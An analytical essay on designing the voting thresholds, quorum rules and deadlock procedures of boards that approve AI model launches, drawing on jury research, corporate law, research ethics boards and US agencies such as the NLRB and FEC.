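Suppose a company appointee has one worrying test result but would still approve the launch if her colleagues had found nothing wrong. When any member can veto, mentioning the result may lead a more cautious colleague to block a launch that she thinks acceptable. If she keeps quiet, she loses nothing, because she can still veto the launch herself if the discussion turns up other problems. Under a simple majority, she has more reason to speak up, because if she came to oppose the launch, five colleagues who didn't know about the result could outvote her.

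Austen-Smith and Feddersen add that members will share everything they know only if they are somewhat unsure of one another's preferences. That condition is hard to meet on a board where everyone expects the company's appointees to favour the launch. It may also be a reason not to have members declare their leanings before they start.

Both results change if members can prove what they know. In models where colleagues can check the evidence, unanimity encourages candour and does better than the other rules. An appointee who has to hand over the test logs has much less room to conceal something than one who can just say "the tests look fine". Others can often check AI safety evidence, such as transcripts, scores and code, but a member can only ask for a document if she knows it exists. A charter that gives every member access to the full test results may therefore remove much of the case against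 unanimity.

Board members' values can also differ so much that no voting rule will make them candid. In Odora's *Deliberation and Voting*, voters sometimes share an interest in finding the right answer and sometimes disagree on ideology. With enough voters, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. A nine-member board may be too small for this result to apply.

Members may also stop deliberating as soon as they have the votes they need. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can gather more information before each vote. At every stage, members choose one of two options or vote to keep looking, and the search ends when enough agree on an option. In the model, higher thresholds led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and simple majorities were more vulnerable to impatient members. On the nine-member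 board, five impatient members can end the inquiry under a simple majority, but they need a sixth under a two-thirds rule.

This seems to contradict Feddersen and Pesendorfer, but the two models differ in what happens after a motion fails. In Chan and colleagues' model the committee collects more evidence, while in the 1998 jury model the decision is final. A high threshold is easier to defend when a failed vote leads to more testing. Companies with a fixed launch date may be unable to give their boards the extra time a high threshold needs to work well.

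### Tests in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the strategic argument with volunteers in groups of three or six. Each group had to decide which of two jars it had been given, which stood in for deciding between guilt and innocence. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately drew one ball, which pointed to the correct jar 70% of the time, and then voted. Some groups needed a majority to choose the jar that stood for guilt, and others needed unanimity. Some could also take a non-binding straw poll first.

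Under unanimity without a poll, volunteers often voted strategically, against what their own ball suggested. The theory predicts that people whose ball suggested innocence would vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were about 36% and 48%, so the larger groups voted this way much less often than predicted.

That gap affects how often the group convicts an innocent defendant. If six people vote to convict against their own ball 65% of the time, the wrongful conviction rate is 19%, compared with about 7% if they do so 48% of the time. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the 1998 prediction. Their experiment therefore supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of how individuals vote more than it supports their warning about group decisions. For a board,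 it suggests that unanimity would still reduce unsafe releases, though by less than the honest-voting table implies.

When volunteers could take a straw poll, most reported their own ball truthfully, so everyone saw evidence that strategic voting would have hidden. The poll was a limited form of discussion, though, because nobody could argue, ask a question or explain a doubt.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let groups communicate more freely. They compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity, in groups whose members all wanted the same outcome and in groups whose members had conflicting interests. Without communication, the three rules produced significantly different decisions, in the direction theory predicts. With communication, these differences shrank significantly, and under every rule the groups came closer to the best payoff available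 to them.

The messages help to explain why. People mostly wrote to the whole group and consistently revealed what they had privately seen, and their messages predicted the group's decision well. This candour is hard to reconcile with theories in which members with different interests withhold information. One possible explanation is that people dislike lying to a group more than the models assume.

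There is also a theoretical reason to expect different voting rules to produce the same decisions. Suppose that members discuss the evidence, agree on what it supports and all vote that way. Under a five-, six-, seven- or eight-vote rule, no single member can change the result by switching sides, so nobody has a reason to. The same discussion can therefore lead to the same decision under each of these rules. Unanimity is the exception, because one member can still overturn the group's agreement.

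A company's choice of threshold can still matter even if the board talks before voting. The volunteers in the experiments had small sums at stake, no employer with an interest in the answer, and as much information to share as anyone else in their group. On a real board, the company appointees may know far more about the model than the outsiders do. The experiments are better evidence for a simpler measure: requiring a full exchange of evidence, and perhaps a straw poll, before any binding vote.

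### When every member relies on the same evidence

In these experiments, each person drew a separate ball. Members of an AI safety board may not have separate evidence. If the company runs the safety evaluations and all nine members read the same report, a flaw in it misleads all of them. Condorcet's theorem then no longer applies, because their mistakes are not independent.

In the extreme case, all nine members follow the same report, which is right 70% of the time. They all vote the same way, so the board releases 30% of unsafe models and holds back 30% of safe ones whether the charter requires five votes or nine.

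A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose the company's tests miss the danger in 10% of unsafe models, and all nine members vote to approve those models. For the other 90%, the members judge independently and each is right 78% of the time. Each member still judges about 70% of unsafe models correctly, and the results for safe models are the same as in the first table.

| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe released, separate evidence | Unsafe released, shared evaluation | Safe held back, either case |
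|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 10.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.43% | 10.1% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 10.0% | 96% |

No threshold gets the rate of unsafe releases below 10%, because voting cannot reveal a danger that no member has seen. Raising the threshold from six votes to nine lowers that rate by only half a percentage point, but the board then holds back 96% of safe models instead of 27%. Discussion would not help either, because no member knows anything about the danger the tests missed that the others don't.

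New evidence does help. If a second set of tests, run by an outside evaluator, halved the share of missed dangers to 5%, the six-vote board would release about 5.5% of unsafe models without holding back any more safe ones. The second set only helps if it covers different things. An evaluator who reruns the company's tests with the company's tools will probably miss the same dangers.

The external auditor could give the committees planned under the White House accord a second source of evidence, but only if it runs its own tests on the model. An auditor could check a company's controls thoroughly without running any.

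## Quorum: how many members, and which ones, must be present

The error rates so far assume that all nine members vote. If some are absent, the board loses some of the accuracy it gains from having many members. When each member is right 70% of the time, a board deciding by simple majority releases 9.9% of unsafe models if nine members vote, 16% if five vote and 22% if three vote. A quorum is the minimum attendance a board needs to make decisions.

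A quorum rule also prevents a few members from acting in the name of the rest. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the company's board had three seats, and its bylaws required a majority of the total number of directors for a quorum. When Farley was the only director left, he issued himself 25 million shares and set his salary at $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either. A judge can apply such a rule by counting the directors present, without deciding whether the pay was fair.

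### How the quorum and the threshold combine

If the nine-member board has a quorum of five and decides by a majority of members present, three votes can be enough to pass a decision. The three company appointees could approve a launch by three votes to two if only two outsiders attended, although outsiders hold six of the nine seats. If the rule is instead a majority of votes cast, one vote can be enough when the other members present abstain.

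A voting threshold measured against all members also sets a minimum number of voters. If a motion needs five votes, at least five members must vote, so a quorum of five adds nothing. The quorum matters when the charter measures the threshold against members present or votes cast.

The table compares quorums for the nine-member board. It lists the votes needed when attendance is at the minimum. The chance of a quorum assumes that each member attends with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

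| Quorum | Votes needed, majority of those present | Votes needed, two-thirds of those present | Chance of a quorum | Absentees who can prevent a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 98% | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 91% | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 74% | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 44% | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 13% | 1 |

Under a simple majority, raising the quorum from five to six is worthwhile. It raises the minimum number of votes needed to win from three to four, so the company appointees can no longer win alone, though it lowers reliability by seven percentage points. Raising the quorum from six to seven lowers reliability by another seventeen points and leaves the minimum at four votes.

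### What a high quorum costs

About one meeting in four fails to reach a quorum of seven. The failure rate may be higher at some times of year, because members take holidays in the same weeks and go to the same conferences. If each member attended 95% of the time, a quorum of seven would be present at 99% of meetings. Letting members join by video is probably the easiest way to raise attendance to that level.

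Members can also stay away on purpose to prevent a meeting. If the quorum is q out of nine, this takes 10 − q absentees, so the three company appointees can do it when the quorum is seven. Suppose all six outsiders want to stop a launch. The appointees would lose by six votes to three if they attended, but if they stay away, the outsiders have no quorum and cannot pass anything. If the model ships unless the board objects, it then ships even though two-thirds of the board opposes it. The appointees have the same blocking power as under a seven-vote threshold, without having to vote for the launch on the record.

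Even with a quorum of five, a minority of a nine-member board can block a motion by boycotting the vote if other members are ill or travelling. If two members are ill and the other seven split four to three in favour of a motion, the three opponents can walk out and leave four people in the room, one short of the quorum. Without other absences, a boycott would need five members, who could have defeated the motion by voting.

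### Meta's Oversight Board

The June 2025 bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board set a much stricter quorum for the panels that decide cases than for meetings of the whole board.

A meeting of the Oversight Board needs a majority of all members, and it adjourns if fewer take part. Members may attend and vote remotely but not by proxy, and a majority of those present decides. The board's charter (2023) allows between 11 and 40 members. With the 22 members that Schuett and colleagues listed in 2023, the quorum would be 12, and 7 votes, a little under a third of the membership, could carry a motion.

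The charter requires a majority of the entire board, which would be twelve votes out of 22, to send a panel's decision to a new panel. For the same step, the bylaws mention only "a majority vote", which under their general rule could mean seven. Under the bylaws, the charter prevails in a conflict, so twelve is the better reading. The bylaws also let members act without a meeting if everyone entitled to vote has advance notice. That clause sets no quorum or required share of the vote, whereas Delaware requires unanimous consent to act without a meeting.

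A standard case goes to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region the content mainly affects. All five must take part, and none may abstain. The panel tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority, so a divided panel needs three votes to decide and cannot tie.

A quorum of every panellist would normally be hard to meet, because a single absence breaks it. If each of the five panellists were independently free 80% of the time, all five would be free on a given day only 33% of the time. The bylaws require the panel to reschedule or replace the missing member, so a panellist cannot stop a case by staying away. Replacement is possible only because the board has 22 members, which leaves seventeen who are not on the panel. A nine-member board that votes on launches as a whole has no other members to use as substitutes.

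### Delaware's rule for directors

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code sets the quorum at a majority of the total number of directors. The certificate of incorporation or the bylaws may raise it, and the bylaws may lower it to as little as one-third unless the certificate forbids that. On a board of nine, the quorum is five by default and three at the lowest. Two is a majority of three, so two of the nine directors could bind the company. A nonstock corporation, a form that many nonprofits take, can go below one-third if its certificate allows.

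Unlike a full board's quorum, a committee's quorum under Section 141(c)(4) is a majority of the directors *then serving*, so empty seats don't count. This rule matters for the independent committees planned under the White House accord. If two members of a three-person safety committee resign, the remaining director is a majority of those serving and can act alone, which Farley could not do on a three-seat board. A company that would rather have its committee stop acting than leave decisions to one director has to set a higher quorum in its bylaws or in the resolution that creates the committee.

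The statute also lets the full board name alternates in advance. The bylaws can let the committee members present, even without a quorum, unanimously choose another director to replace an absent colleague at that meeting. Such a bylaw keeps a committee working, but on a divided committee it lets whoever attends choose the substitutes. Section 141 does not require substitutes to be independent of management, so a company that has promised an independent committee should add that condition itself.

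### US research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects. Section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Under section 46.108, the board can review a study at a meeting only if a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist. Approval requires a majority of those present.

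Guidance issued jointly by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration in 2017 describes a quorum as the minimum "number and type" of members. If the only non-scientist leaves early, the board must stop voting, however many scientists remain. The guidance also corrects the common practice of calculating a majority as "half plus one", which works only for even numbers. On a board of nine, it gives five and a half, which a board might round up to six, although five is a majority.

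The regulation requires the non-scientist to be present, but the other members can outvote her. The board must also include an unaffiliated member, but that person doesn't have to attend, so a hospital's board can approve a study with nobody from outside the hospital in the room. A company could make the same mistake if its charter required a majority of outside members on the board but not at its meetings.

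Conflicts of interest can also make a quorum harder to reach. The regulation bars members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflict, except to provide information. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences's *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025) recognizes that a board can lose its quorum when such members withdraw, and it halts further votes until enough members return. If the nine-member board applied this rule and the three company appointees had to step aside on every launch, five of the six outsiders would have to attend. At 80% attendance, the board would have a quorum 66% of the time, compared with 98% when all nine members count.

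Delaware law, by contrast, lets disinterested directors approve a deal even if they are fewer than a quorum. An AI safety board's charter should state which approach it follows, because otherwise a dispute about who has a conflict also becomes a dispute about whether the meeting was valid.

### Composition quorums for AI boards

A composition quorum requires certain kinds of members to be present, as well as a minimum number. An AI safety board could use one to ensure that its meetings include outsiders, or someone who can read the test results critically.

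On the nine-member board, requiring three outsiders to be present stops the three company appointees from winning alone when a decision needs a majority of members present, since three votes out of six are not a majority. If the board counts only votes cast, one outsider's abstention would let the appointees win by three to two. Requiring four outsiders would prevent this. The board would meet a quorum of five members, including four outsiders, at 90% of meetings.

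The drawback of the composition rule is that any three outsiders can prevent a meeting by staying away, whereas without the rule it takes five absentees. Where the board must approve each launch, three outsiders who could not have defeated a motion by voting can delay a launch for as long as they stay away.

The problem is far worse when only one member fills the required role. Suppose only one member can judge tests for help with biological weapons, and the charter requires her presence. The board could then meet 79% of the time, and she could stop any decision by not attending, without giving a reason. With two such members, the board could meet 95% of the time, and both would have to stay away to block a vote. With three, it could meet nearly 98% of the time, about the same as without the requirement. So a charter should not require a particular kind of member to be present unless the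 board has at least two of them.

If a quorum requires a particular member, whoever appoints that member can stop the board from meeting. Suppose the company appoints the required biology expert and leaves the seat empty after she resigns. The board then cannot meet, and if models ship unless the board objects, every launch goes ahead. This is a better argument against composition quorums than the inconvenience of a failed meeting, and it applies to any required member the company selects.

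A charter can reduce the risk that absences block a decision by requiring certain members to be present for some votes and not others. Research ethics boards already vary this requirement by subject. AAHRPP, an organisation that accredits research ethics programmes, expects a prisoner representative to be present when a board reviews research on prisoners. Under the UAMS policy, the board defers a study that requires a reviewer with a particular background if none is present. An AI board could require four outsiders to be present for a vote to approve a launch but not for a vote to pause one, so that their absence could delay a launch but not prevent a pause.

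A board can also get expert advice without giving the expert a veto. The federal rules let a research ethics board invite specialists, who may advise but not vote. If a model is already in use and may be causing harm, a written opinion from such a specialist could take the place of a required member who cannot be reached in time.

Members may also disagree about which category someone belongs to, such as whether a former employee who still holds shares is an outsider. The federal rules require each research ethics board to keep a list of its members with their qualifications, the capacity in which they serve and any relationship with the institution, including as a stockholder or paid consultant. An AI board could do the same and settle each member's category on appointment, before anyone knows which meetings will depend on it.

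### Boards that lose their quorum

Vacancies can last much longer than absences, sometimes for years. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave, and the four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three. The law set the quorum of such a group at two, so the remaining two members kept deciding cases after the other two terms expired. They decided almost 600 between January 2008 and March 2010, according to Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority to Act*.

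In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the two sitting members of the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases, as SCOTUSblog's *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board* records. Two members could act as a quorum when one member of a group of three was missing, but not when the group had only two members left. The two members were a Democrat and a Republican, and every decision needed both of them, so neither party controlled the board. The ruling still put the authority behind almost 600 decisions in doubt.

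A labour board that decides a case without a quorum can decide it again, but an AI board's mistake is harder to correct, because a company cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. The AI board therefore has to check that it has a quorum before the vote and record this in the minutes. HHS recommends minutes detailed enough to show that a quorum was present throughout the meeting.

The NLRB lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox, and did not regain it until two new members took office on 7 January 2026. In the meantime, the board could issue no final decisions, but its regional offices still investigated some complaints and held union elections, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the board confirmed, in its first published decision after the gap,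 that regional directors may keep using their delegated powers if it loses its quorum again. Only three of the five seats were filled in April 2026, so one departure would have left the board without a quorum.

Courts can be slow to restore a lost quorum, as the case of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows. This bipartisan board of five reviews how US counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. On 21 January 2025, three of its members were asked to resign or were already due to leave.

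The White House gave Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, members of the civil liberties oversight board, two days to resign and dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair's planned departure left the board with one member, a Republican. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

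LeBlanc and Felten sued, and the case has gone back and forth since:

- On 21 May 2025 a district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the two men's reinstatement.
- On 1 July an appeals court order, the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), suspended that ruling. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case.
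- In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. It ruled by six votes to three that the president had lawfully fired a Federal Trade Commission member without cause, and overturned a precedent 91 years old, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).
- In November 2026 the appeal resumed. The two men's lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President, as Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reported on 17 November. The judges had not yet ruled.

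Felten would no longer benefit much from winning the lawsuit, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recognised his right to stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. It recognised LeBlanc's right to stay until January 2028.

The agency has kept publishing, and in April 2026 it released a staff report on section 702, a surveillance law that Congress had to renew that month or let lapse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) found a strong case for renewal in the report. But the members don't vote on a staff report, so Congress did not learn how a bipartisan board would have divided over the findings.

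*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over government agencies and does not govern a company's contract with its safety board, but the practical problem is similar. A company that can remove members, or decline to replace them, does not need to overrule its board to stop it from making decisions. Members can also stop a board from making decisions by resigning. When nine of Axon's eleven members resigned in protest, the two who remained could not have made up a majority quorum.

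### Keeping a board able to act

Alternates are the simplest remedy for ordinary absences. If every member of the nine-member board had an alternate who was also free 80% of the time, somebody would fill each seat at 96% of meetings, and a quorum of seven would fail less than once in 200 meetings. An outside member's alternate also has to come from outside and needs the same access to test results, or the board will have every seat filled but be poorly informed. Alternates help less against a boycott, because a faction's alternates can stay away too.

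A second meeting with a lower quorum deals with boycotts better. Suppose the board needs seven members at the first meeting and five at a second a week later. If attendance at each meeting is independent, at least one would reach quorum 99.5% of the time, and the three company appointees could delay a decision by a week by staying away but could not prevent it. However, a quorum of five would let three votes pass a motion, which the higher quorum was meant to prevent. A charter can avoid this by requiring at least four votes in favour at the second meeting and limiting it to the motions announced for the first.

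Some organisations have rules that let a meeting continue after a walk-out. Pacifica's *Article Six, Meetings of the Board of Directors, Section 5*, from the bylaws of an American nonprofit radio network, lets the remaining directors pass motions with the votes that would make up a majority of a quorum. On the nine-member board with a quorum of five, that would be three votes. If seven members attended and the four outsiders among them left in protest, the three appointees could pass a motion they would have lost by four votes to three had everyone stayed. Requiring a majority of those present at the start would prevent this, because the motion would need four votes.

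Vacancies need a deadline and a consequence. If the Oversight Board's membership no longer covers all seven of its regions, the board may continue to operate but must restore the balance within six months, with no penalty for missing that date. For an AI board, the obvious penalty is to bar the company from releasing a new model while a required seat stays empty past the deadline. If the company fills the seats, this gives it a reason to hurry. If the board fills its own seats, members who want to block a release would have a reason to leave one empty, so the charter would need an outside body to make the appointment.

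A member whose term has ended could also stay until a successor arrives, as Felten was entitled to do for up to a year. This prevents gaps when terms expire, but not when members resign or are dismissed. In those cases, it matters most whether the quorum is based on the members still serving or on all seats. Suppose four of the six outsiders resign, leaving two outsiders and three company appointees. If the quorum is a majority of the members still serving, the three appointees can meet by themselves and approve a launch. If it is a majority of all nine seats, all five members must attend, but the appointees still win by three votes to two. Only a requirement that at least three outsiders be present would stop them, and it would also keep the board from acting at all, since only two outsiders remain.

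## Deadlock, tie-breaking and override by the company

A board can deadlock and pass no motion even when every member is present. The default outcome then applies to the launch unless the charter provides a way to break the deadlock. If the board decides, the company may still have the power to override it.

### How a board deadlocks

The simplest cause of deadlock is an even number of voters, which a single absence or recusal (a member stepping aside because of a conflict of interest) creates on the nine-member board. If the remaining eight vote by simple majority and each is independently right 70% of the time, they tie in 14% of votes. If all three company appointees step aside from launch votes, the six outsiders tie in 19% of them.

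High voting thresholds cause more deadlock than an even number of members does. Suppose all nine members of a board vote, each independently has a 70% chance of favouring a launch, and a motion to approve or stop it needs six votes. Neither side reaches six in 25% of cases. That rises to 53% with a threshold of seven and 96% if the vote must be unanimous.

These figures assume that members judge independently. If the six outsiders instead formed two blocs of three, each voting as a unit and right 70% of the time, the blocs would disagree, and the vote would tie, 42% of the time. Blocs also make deadlocks last longer, because persuading one member doesn't change the vote if she still votes with her bloc.

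Deadlock helps whichever side prefers the default outcome, so that side has little reason to compromise. The default therefore affects the terms of any agreement as well as what happens without one.

### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party. It needs four votes to open an investigation, settle a case or issue a rule. A 3–3 vote ends an enforcement case without action, which favours the accused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009), Congress intended this structure to guard against partisan enforcement.

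The advocacy group Public Citizen, which wants stricter regulation, has counted the commission's split votes on proposed enforcement actions. The table shows selected years from Holman and Winchester's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*.

| Year | Split votes | All enforcement votes | Share split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9 | 1,036 | 0.9% |
| 2006 | 5 | 569 | 0.9% |
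| 2008 | 14 | 140 | 10% |
| 2013 | 46 | 204 | 22.5% |
| 2014 | 21 | 185 | 11.4% |
| 2016 | 95 | 364 | 26% |
| 2019 | 132 | 386 | 34.2% |

About 1% of enforcement votes split from 2003 to 2007, compared with about 22% from 2008 to 2019. Part of the rise comes from a drop in the total number of votes, but the number of split votes also rose, from 9 to 132. The commission had six seats and a four-vote rule throughout, so the even number of seats cannot explain the change by itself.

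Bloc voting explains more of the deadlock. The Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that members of the Federal Election Commission always divided along party lines when they deadlocked. Ravel (2017), in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, a report she issued as a commissioner, blamed the three Republicans for blocking enforcement. She cited an NBC News analysis of votes on whether to investigate, in which the Republicans voted together 98% of the time and the other three commissioners 87% of the time, so both sides voted as blocs.

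By Ravel's count, deadlock ended none of the cases closed in 2006 and 12.5% of those closed in 2016. She also argued that the threat of deadlock weakened the cases that went ahead, because commissioners who wanted a full investigation had to accept a narrow one or get none. Civil penalties in enforcement cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to $595,425 in 2016, which fits her account, although fewer or smaller violations could also have reduced them.

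Commissioners and their critics disagree about how often the Federal Election Commission splits largely because they use different denominators. Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*, told a House committee that 59% of the cases the commission discussed in closed session in 2018 had at least one split vote. The share drops to 26% if it includes cases that commissioners settled on paper without a meeting, and to 15% if it also includes routine fines and mediated cases. The choice of denominator can also affect whether a trend is visible. Petersen and Hunter's table for Congress, in *Attachment B*, shows that the share of all closed cases with at least one split vote was 26.2% in 2012, peaked at 39.8% in 2015 and was 26.3% in 2018.

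A split vote is also a poor measure of deadlock, because commissioners sometimes propose motions they expect to lose. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor explain in *Supplemental Responses* that a member may want to record a first preference or test support before agreeing to something else. Of 451 cases that the commission discussed from April 2019 and closed by May 2023, 64% had at least one split vote, but only 14% split on every vote before the vote to close the file. Weintraub, who accused her Republican colleagues of blocking enforcement, put the share that deadlocked entirely at 16% in *Supplementary Responses* (2019). Commissioners on opposite sides of the dispute therefore agree that roughly one contested case in seven ended with no decision on its substance. An AI safety board that wants to know whether its threshold is too high should count the matters that ended without a decision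 and ignore motions that failed along the way.

Vacancies make matters worse because the law requires four votes however many commissioners are serving. A commission of four can act only if all four agree, and a smaller one cannot act at all. By October 2026 the commission had only two members, and its backlog of enforcement cases had grown in a year from 154 to 307, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the commission will probably dismiss dozens of complaints outright, which would help the accused as much as winning their cases.

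Smith, chair of the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes much campaign finance regulation, defends the design. He argues that if commissioners are experts and they divide evenly, the agency has not failed by declining to act, and that if they are party politicians, a tie stops either party from using the law against the other. He also asks why a 3–3 vote that ends a case is any worse than a 3–2 vote that ends it.

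His argument works only if mistakenly doing nothing is less harmful than mistakenly acting. That is plausible when acting means penalising a political campaign. On an AI safety board, it is true only if a tied vote blocks the model's release. Otherwise, a tie allows the release of a model that half the members consider dangerous.

### Hung juries

Criminal juries deadlock less often than the calculations for independent voters would suggest. About 6% of felony jury trials in the United States ended with a hung jury, according to the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*. Kalven and Zeisel's study found 5.5% in 1966. Nearly all these juries needed a unanimous vote of twelve, so the low rates suggest that discussion, pressure or strong evidence brings most groups to agreement.

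Weaker voting rules produce fewer hung juries, though how many fewer is uncertain. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) starts from a hung jury rate of 6.2% and evidence that 58% of hung juries end with three or more jurors in the minority. Accepting ten votes out of twelve would resolve only the other 42%, cutting the rate to about 3.6% if juries deliberated as before. A blog post, *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), puts the rate below 1% in Oregon, which then accepted ten votes in most felony cases, but above 20% for felony trials in some California counties. Those counties required unanimity, but places with far lower rates did too, so Oregon's low rate cannot all be credited to its rule.

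Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's experiment, published in 1983 as *Inside the Jury*, isolated the effect of the voting rule. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) describes the design. The researchers recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, formed 69 juries of twelve, and showed each the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial. They randomly assigned each jury a rule requiring twelve, ten or eight votes for a verdict. Each juror recorded a preferred verdict before deliberating. A jury that reported deadlock heard a filmed request from the judge to try again, and the researchers declared it hung only if the second attempt failed.

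Juries that needed fewer votes reached their verdicts sooner, and members of small factions took less part in the discussion. Random assignment makes the voting rule the likely cause. However, all 69 juries judged the same case, a stabbing outside a bar in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and Saltzburg warned that the researchers may have overestimated what they had proved. According to a research summary from the reference publisher EBSCO, small factions took less part because a majority that has enough votes no longer needs to consider the other side.

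Real juries behave similarly. Diamond and colleagues studied videotapes of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could return a verdict. Most juries debated at length, but jurors knew they didn't have to resolve every disagreement, and some became dismissive of holdouts whose votes they no longer needed. Jurors on both sides of divided verdicts rated their juries as less thorough and less open-minded than jurors who reached unanimous verdicts did. Harder cases might cause both the division and the lower ratings, so the voting rule may not be the whole cause. The researchers also found no sign that the outvoted jurors were irrational or eccentric, which weakens the usual argument for letting a majority ignore them.

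A lower threshold would prevent some deadlocks on the nine-member board, but besides changing the error rates, it may let the majority outvote the members who noticed something the others missed. A charter could keep a six-vote threshold and also require the majority to hear and answer the minority's objections before the vote counts.

No voting rule removes the causes of disagreement. The National Center for State Courts' *Hung juries are they a problem* identifies the three most important factors in jury deadlock as ambiguous evidence, poor group dynamics and jurors' attitudes about fairness. Better tests of a model would reduce the ambiguity but would not fix poor group dynamics on a board.

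### Ways to break a deadlock

A board with an odd number of seats often has an even number of members voting. If each member attends 80% of the time, the nine-member board has an even number present at about half its meetings. With 95% attendance, this still happens at three meetings in ten. An odd number also doesn't help when a motion needs two-thirds. When it does prevent ties, it may let one bloc decide. Smith points out that the five-seat Federal Communications Commission split 3–2 along party lines on 26% of its major orders under one chairman, so the party with three seats won all of those votes.

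A casting vote gives the chair a second vote in a tie. It is quick but no more accurate than a coin toss, because when eight equally competent members split four to four, the chair has a 50% chance of being right. If each member is right 70% of the time, a board of eight with a casting vote is right 87% of the time, the same as a board of seven. If the chair is instead a ninth member who votes only to break ties, the figure rises to 90%. Either way, the power to appoint the chair matters a lot on a board with stable blocs, because a company that holds it wins every tie.

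Members could also vote again after a delay, which gives them time to read, run tests or cool down. Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with fewer votes on a jury's first ballot ended up winning in about one case in ten, so positions do shift. But without new evidence, members who belong to blocs have little reason to change their votes. If models ship unless the board objects, the charter also needs a standstill clause that forbids the company from launching before the second vote.

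When a board deadlocks on a broad motion, a narrower one may still pass. Members who disagree about a public launch may agree on a release to 500 testers, or on a launch without the model's ability to run code. FEC commissioners who deadlock on a broad theory of a case sometimes agree on a smaller one in the same way. Smith thinks this shows the structure working properly, because the final decision rests on firmer ground. Ravel thinks it lets violators escape with a token penalty. The side that has to make concessions depends on what happens if the vote fails. At the FEC, a failed vote means no enforcement, so the commissioners who want enforcement have to concede. If an AI board must approve each launch, a failed vote blocks the launch, so the company has to offer limits on the release.

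Referring deadlocks to the company's directors gives the decision to people who can bind the company, but it can also let the company overrule the safety board without using its override or explaining itself. Suppose the charter requires six votes for any decision and sends deadlocks to the directors. Five members oppose a launch, while the three company appointees and one outsider support it. Neither side has six votes, so the directors decide, and they can approve the launch by an ordinary majority although most of the safety board opposed it. A charter can close this loophole by keeping the launch on hold during the referral and making the directors meet the same conditions as for an override.

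An outside arbiter avoids that conflict of interest, provided the company doesn't choose and pay the arbiter alone. The arbiter must understand the evidence, sign confidentiality terms and be available within days. Members may also take extreme positions if they expect the arbiter to choose a compromise. Salary arbitration in American baseball discourages this by having each side make a final offer and requiring the arbitrator to choose one of them. In a dispute over a launch, each faction would submit a complete set of release conditions, and an unreasonable set would probably lose. This method suits disputes over how to release a model better than disputes over whether it is safe to release at all.

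### Evenly split companies and joint ventures

Business partners who each control half of a company's board can also deadlock, and the legal remedy is harsh. Section 226 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian if the directors are too divided to act, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. In 2015 the court used its powers to order the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders had fallen out.

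Joint ventures, which two or more firms own together, commonly write their own procedure for deadlocks to avoid going to court. A typical agreement first gives senior executives from each owner a fixed period to settle the dispute, and may then bring in a mediator or an expert. If that fails, one owner may be able to name a price at which the other must either buy the first owner's share or sell its own. The owner naming the price doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling, so it has reason to name a fair one, and both owners have reason to settle before that stage.

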